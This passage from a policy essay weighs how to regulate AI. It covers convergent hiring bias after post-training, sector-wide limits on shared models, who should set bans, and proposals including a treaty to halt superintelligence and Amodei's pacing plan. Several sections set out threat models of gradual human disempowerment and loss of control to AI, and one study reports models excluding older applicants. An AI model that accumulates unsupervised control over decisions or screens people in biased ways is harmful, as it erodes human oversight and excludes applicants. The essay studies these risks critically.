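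*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found something similar in hiring. The researchers gave ten models from ten companies a job advertisement and two invented candidates, and asked which one to interview. The test covered 76 occupations and varied one candidate's apparent race, gender and age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. Systemic exclusion, in which the same applicant loses out across the models, rose from 5.6 per cent before post-training to 17.3 per cent after it.

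Some of that agreement is desirable, because post-training also made the models better at matching candidates' skills to the job. But it made them 3.6 per cent less likely to choose older applicants, and exclusion rates ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups. An older applicant might therefore be rejected by several employers even if they had bought different products. All ten models were fairly small, so the figures may differ for the strongest models.

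Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of systemic exclusion, although Raghavan helped formalise the worry about shared algorithms in 2021. A shared program also has a practical advantage, since one correction reaches every employer, but this helps only if somebody finds the fault.

In finance, the danger still seems to lie mostly ahead. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament in April 2026 that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system. But she expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Bank is working on simulations of AI trading agents to learn when they would all buy or sell together.

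### Are the theories too speculative to act on?

One criticism of the accumulative theory is that its causal chains are too long. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes has five steps, and if each had an even chance of following the one before, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent. But the theory doesn't depend on one sequence. With twenty independent sequences like this, the chance that at least one would be completed is about 47 per cent. Neither figure is a forecast, because real sequences would overlap and nobody knows the probability of any step. They do show that establishing that one sequence is unlikely doesn't refute the theory.

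Another criticism is that societies adapt. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both theories include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. People form movements, go on strike and vote for new laws. American screenwriters, for example, demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. Institutions also differ, and Jedlička thinks Europe's social protections might absorb job losses better than the American system would. A uniform worldwide slide into powerlessness therefore seems unlikely.

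Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this, arguing that countries and companies that hold back will fall behind and that AI policing could stop protests before they grow. Jedlička accepts that societies are not certain to cope with AI more intelligent than people, and warns that resistance could itself lead to violent conflict. The ban on nudifier apps is recent evidence that governments can respond to a new harm, but the apps' victims could show exactly what had happened to them, while people who slowly lose influence may have no particular event to complain about.

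The theories are also hard to test, because nobody knows where the thresholds lie. Kasirzadeh treats the complexity as a reason to monitor more closely and run simulations. The theories are a reasonable basis for collecting data but would be a poor one for a ban, since almost any bad news could seem to confirm them.

Some parts of the theory can be checked. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of the economy's income that goes to workers, which they put at about 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. A lasting fall would be consistent with the theory, but it could also have other causes, such as weaker competition between companies. The share also doesn't measure workers' political influence.

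The most practical worry is that the theory could justify regulating everything, since every use adds a little to society's dependence on AI. Arbel and colleagues do want governments to regulate AI as a technology, in addition to setting rules for particular applications. But a regulator can limit the total without treating each use as dangerous, just as fisheries authorities limit the total catch without claiming that any one boat could deplete the stock.

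### Limits on the total

To meet the objection, a two-tier scheme would first need to measure how much a sector depends on AI and how similar its systems are. A supervisor could test all ten lending programs on the records of the same 1,000 past borrowers. If each program misjudged 50 borrowers, two programs whose mistakes were independent would share only two or three of them. Some extra overlap is unavoidable, because some borrowers are hard for any program to predict. But if two programs shared 40 mistakes, the supervisor should treat them almost as one program, even if different companies sold them.

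Banks could also practise working without their programs for a day each year, to check whether their staff can still assess a loan. Across the whole economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. Such data are scarce. In an October 2025 report, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, finds dependence on outside suppliers and correlations between markets particularly hard to monitor.

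Britain has begun to supervise the suppliers its financial system depends on. In July 2026 the government put the cloud services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under the joint oversight of three regulators, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. The government added five more suppliers in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). These powers are meant for failures and disruptions of a supplier's service, so they are less suited to a model that keeps running but gives every bank the same wrong answer.

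For that second danger, a regulator could set a limit across a whole sector, for example by allowing no more than 30 per cent of small-business lending to depend on programs that make the same mistakes. Lenders beyond that share would have to switch to a different model or use human loan officers. This need not make decisions worse. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people.

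The regulator would also need the power to move a use between groups because it had spread, even if no single system had failed its tests. Automated lending might need only testing while it made up a tenth of all loans, but a licence once it made up half. If banks could no longer lend without it, the regulator could ban them from replacing more loan officers until they could lend without it again.

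Such limits would work better against joint failures than against gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that a gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event. Much of the response would therefore have to go well beyond approving products and address how society absorbs AI and whether people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit sacrifices, the harder companies and countries will try to avoid it. They add that nobody yet has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. A stopgap is still worth having if it keeps enough people in banks, ministries and armies who know how to do the work and can refuse an order.

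## Who would sort the uses, and could the bans be enforced?

Like a limit on automated lending, every ban in a two-tier scheme protects people only if someone sets it and notices when it is broken. A legislature could write a fixed list of banned uses or let an agency amend the list. Courts could punish harmful uses after the event. The law could also make developers prove a use is safe before they start.

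### Legislature, agency, court or developer

| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Openness to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature with a fixed list | Months or years for each change | Thin, mostly borrowed from witnesses | Strong, since voters can remove members | High, but partly in public |
| Agency that can amend the list | Weeks or months | Good, if it can pay enough to hire specialists | Indirect, through ministers and courts | High and harder to see, since officials may want jobs in the industry |
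| Courts after the event | Years, and only after harm | Depends on expert witnesses | Public reasons and a right of appeal | Low, though rich defendants can afford better lawyers |
| Developers who must prove safety | As fast as they can produce the proof | The best available | Weak, unless an outsider checks the proof | Very high, since they profit from the answer |

A legislature's slowness does little harm in the clearest cases. Giving AI authority to launch nuclear weapons will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, so lawmakers can ban it once and leave the law alone. But they are too slow for a danger that arrives with a new model. European lawmakers did ban nudifier apps within a year of the Grok scandal, but largely because they were already negotiating a suitable bill.

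An agency can act faster than a legislature, and American drug law shows how to limit its power. If a new drug poses an imminent hazard to public safety, the Drug Enforcement Administration can ban it for two years and extend the ban by one year. The ban then lapses unless the agency has completed the full procedure for a permanent ban or Congress acts.

Without a procedure like this, an agency can act quickly and still not be accountable. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. It cited national security concerns but did not define them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. If an agency doesn't explain its concerns, the company can't fix the problem and outsiders can't judge whether the order is prudent or politically motivated.

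David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, would rely mainly on courts. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the two companies to stop asking for an approval process, arguing that product liability and market pressure already discipline them. The EU is also strengthening liability, and from 9 December 2026 its rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability.

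Liability works well for a hiring program, because the vendor can usually pay the people the program harmed. Liability deters less as the possible damage grows, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Ten million deaths, valued at $10 million each, would come to $100 trillion, about a year's output of the world economy.

Developers know their systems best, but aviation shows the danger of letting them judge their own safety evidence. American regulators delegated much of the 737 MAX's safety certification to Boeing employees. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

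A sensible scheme would have the legislature name a few permanent bans and set the criteria for adding more. An agency could ban other uses temporarily, but each ban would lapse unless the legislature confirmed it. Developers would have to prove safety only for uses similar to banned ones, and the agency would check the proof. Courts would hear appeals and award compensation to people harmed by uses that remain legal.

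### Sorting 10,000 uses

Even a good test will mostly flag the wrong uses if catastrophic ones are rare. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 uses of AI are catastrophic, and that a regulator's test gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time for both kinds. On average it flags

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 catastrophic uses

9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5 ordinary uses

That makes about 509 flagged uses, of which only 1 in 54 is catastrophic. The test also misses, on average, one catastrophic use for every two times a regulator does the whole exercise. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one in a single exercise is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40 per cent.

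The regulator could do better by testing fewer uses, screening them first with simple factual questions, such as whether a system controls weapons, handles dangerous pathogens, runs critical infrastructure, or copies or improves AI. Suppose 200 uses meet at least one of these criteria, including all ten catastrophic ones. The table compares the results, with and without an independent second review that is also 95 per cent accurate.

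| Procedure | Catastrophic uses flagged | Ordinary uses flagged | Chance of missing at least one catastrophic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 10,000 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 40% |
| Test all 10,000, then review the flagged uses | 9.0 | 25 | 64% |
| Test a shortlist of 200 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 40% |
| Test the shortlist, then review the flagged uses | 9.0 | 0.5 | 64% |

If the shortlist contains every catastrophic use, it removes nearly all the false alarms without making a miss more likely. The second review removes most of the remaining false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous uses. A second reviewer should therefore release a use only on strong evidence that it is harmless. If the reviewer kept 99 per cent of the catastrophic uses and released 90 per cent of the ordinary ones, the chance of a miss would be 46 per cent instead of 64, and about one ordinary use from the shortlist would stay flagged.

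Wrongly flagging a harmless product does less damage than missing a use that could cause extinction. The company can appeal, and if it wins, it has lost only some months of sales, whereas extinction is irreversible. The regulator should therefore err toward flagging uses, but attach only a mild consequence to a flag, such as a three-month suspension, and leave permanent bans to the second review. If a suspension cost $1 million on average, suspending 500 ordinary uses would cost $500 million, while suspending the nine or ten on the shortlist would cost about $10 million.

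Long lists also undermine trust in the bans, a harm that monetary estimates leave out. If 53 bans in 54 are mistakes, companies will assume that the next one is too, and will fight the ban that matters as hard as the rest. With a short list, however, the regulator never tests a catastrophic use that nobody thought to ask about. Only incident reports and audits of permitted uses protect against that.

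### What makes a ban enforceable

A correct list of banned uses achieves nothing if people can ignore it. Enforcement is easiest when inspectors can see the activity, the activity depends on a few suppliers, the law sets a limit inspectors can measure, and offenders lose more than they gain. The ban on CFCs nearly met all four conditions, but AI meets them unevenly.

| Target | Can inspectors see it? | Are there few suppliers? | Can they check the limit? | Do penalties matter? |
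|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Yes, from their size and power use | Yes | Partly, since they need access to see what the chips are doing | Yes, since the owners have much to lose |
| Downloadable models | They can see publication but not private use | Few publishers of the strongest models, countless users | Before publication only | For known publishers, but hardly for anonymous users |
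| Secret state programmes | Only through leaks, spying and traces such as power use | Yes, unless the state makes its own chips | Only if the state admits inspectors | Sanctions hurt weak states more than strong ones |

Large data centres are the easiest target for enforcement. One with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws roughly as much power as 100,000 American homes. The chip supply chain is also narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' finest features. But a satellite photograph can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

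For downloadable models, the only good moment to enforce a ban is before publication, because afterwards an inspector would have to search private computers.

States can hide far more than companies can, as the Soviet Union showed when it hid its biological weapons. They can imprison whistleblowers and put a data centre inside a military base. They still need chips, so enforcers can put some pressure on them through suppliers, but less on a country that makes its own.

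The strongest candidate for a ban, AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons, is one of the hardest to inspect. Software in a command bunker uses no unusual amount of power and needs no special chips, and no nuclear state will show a rival its launch codes. This ban therefore has to depend mainly on the fourth condition. A government has its own reasons to comply even if nobody can check, because cheating would gain it a little speed but risk an accidental war.

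### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Cheating on a ban on superintelligence could look much more rewarding, so its supporters have had to take verification seriously. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, sets out a treaty led by the United States and China. It would sort training runs by size:

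- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, they may do as they like.

People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But the upper limit on training is low. The researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. They defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous.

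Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in 18 days and the upper one in about five years. A smuggler with 1,600 chips, worth about $50 million, could reach the upper threshold in 18 days. The treaty therefore depends on finding the chips that already exist as well as tracking new ones.

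Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, power consumption data, informants and surprise inspections to find them. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking. The United States and China would each verify compliance independently, because neither would trust the other's assurances.

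The most controversial part of the treaty is a ban on work to make general AI more efficient. The reason is that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, by the researchers' estimate. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take a twenty-seventh as many in three years, and 16 hidden chips could do that computation in 67 days. Officials would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and spying, which the researchers consider feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, and this ban meets the conditions for enforcement less well than any other part of the treaty.

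The plan assumes that building advanced AI will continue to require many specialised chips, that the American and Chinese governments will come to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other, and that other states will then join, whether for the benefits or under the threat of sanctions. The researchers believe the plan would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it in 2025, but concede that the political will did not exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding limits later.

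The researchers also acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful abilities, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and hurt companies and financial markets. Governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing. The researchers reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a worse threat to freedom. That reply will persuade only those who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because everyone else would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a danger they consider uncertain.

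### Deterrence, and the fear of falling behind

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a policy that needs no treaty. They expect rival powers to sabotage any state that seems about to gain dominance through AI, first with spying and cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those fail, with physical attacks on its data centres. This threat should deter each state from racing ahead. They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They combine it with controls on chips and model files to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and with investment in their own country's strength.

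Deterrence has the advantage that rivals need not trust each other or admit inspectors. But like a treaty, it requires governments to know what their rivals are building, which is harder to find out without inspectors. A government has to learn of a rival's project in time, judge that it has gone too far, and damage it without starting a war. Under a treaty, each side would at least know in advance what the other will not accept. Deterrence has no agreed threshold at which ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance, so a nervous government might attack a data centre that was training a harmless model, and the owner's government might respond with force.

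Both plans include sabotage, as the main safeguard in one and the last resort in the other. Under the treaty, members could turn to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work if diplomacy and sanctions failed against a state that broke it.

Both are answers to the fear that a country that bans something will hand the lead to its rivals. That fear is well founded if one country alone bans advanced training. The institute's researchers estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The fear is much less justified for bans on particular uses, because a country that keeps AI out of nuclear launch or forbids undisclosed impersonation gives its rivals almost no advantage.

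### Amodei's plan to block particular models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares the fear of rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that people can build AI safely. The essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law under which the most advanced models would face five controls:

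1. The company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a model or use it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a tester with a government licence, checks the model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. The company waits before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one.
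5. A qualified agency blocks models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Officials could stop a training run as well as a release. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that the second and fifth controls together come close to a "license to train", since the agency could act even without an imminent danger. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such orders to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. The Commerce Department's order shows that such decisions are a real risk.

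This approach would prohibit models case by case. Congress would not have to define superintelligence, as the Sanders-Casar bill tries to do, because the agency would judge each model on its test results. Few companies train models at this level, so the agency could study every one closely instead of sorting thousands. The weak point is the choice of who bears the burden of proof when the results are unclear, which would affect the outcome more than any of the five controls.

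The waiting period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a laboratory produced a new generation every six months, a 90-day wait would keep its newest model out of that work half the time, and a 14-day wait about a thirteenth of the time. The gap shows how little a company will slow down while its rivals don't have to. Amodei concludes, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

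OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal the same day. They want shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they would raise those limits only as companies prove their safeguards work. But as Parekh notes, they give the government no role and propose no way to enforce the limits.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts its premise that careful work can make the risks very small. He objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If nobody yet knows how to control a much more capable system, an agency that approves models one at a time could approve a fatal one even if its developer had followed every rule.

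### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he wrote that tests, audits and resident evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company with sales of $100 billion, and 40 per cent for a company with sales of $50 million.

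In October Sacks accepted that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection to the bill's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations has some merit. If renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour, a training run of that size costs about $17 million, which many startups can raise.

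The objection is weaker against the November plan, which Parekh says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei also now prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing. A bill could also exempt companies below a certain revenue, as California's law does for its heavier duties. But exempting small developers completely would go too far. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

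Sacks would rely on the leading companies to slow down voluntarily and on liability for any harm they still cause. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued. This is evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, since a company writing rules purely for its own benefit would probably have asked for that protection.

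Some critics share the suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI don't design. A sponsor's self-interest is a reason to examine a rule closely, but it doesn't prove the rule is bad. Lawmakers could reduce companies' influence by paying evaluators from a levy, instead of letting companies choose and pay their own, and by barring senior officials from joining those companies for some years after they leave office.

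### The American government's position

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. In September 2026 the president and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but there was no new law by early December. Sacks says safety is up to the developers, and said of the public's fears, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

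The administration has objected to general rules, but it used its national security powers against a particular company in its order to Anthropic. This approach gives it some of the control Amodei proposes without the published tests or procedures, so developers can't tell in advance what would lead to a ban.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill. It would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Trump has signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but Amodei wants any federal law to leave the states free to go further. Neither California's law on catastrophic risk nor New York's gives an official the power to stop a training run.
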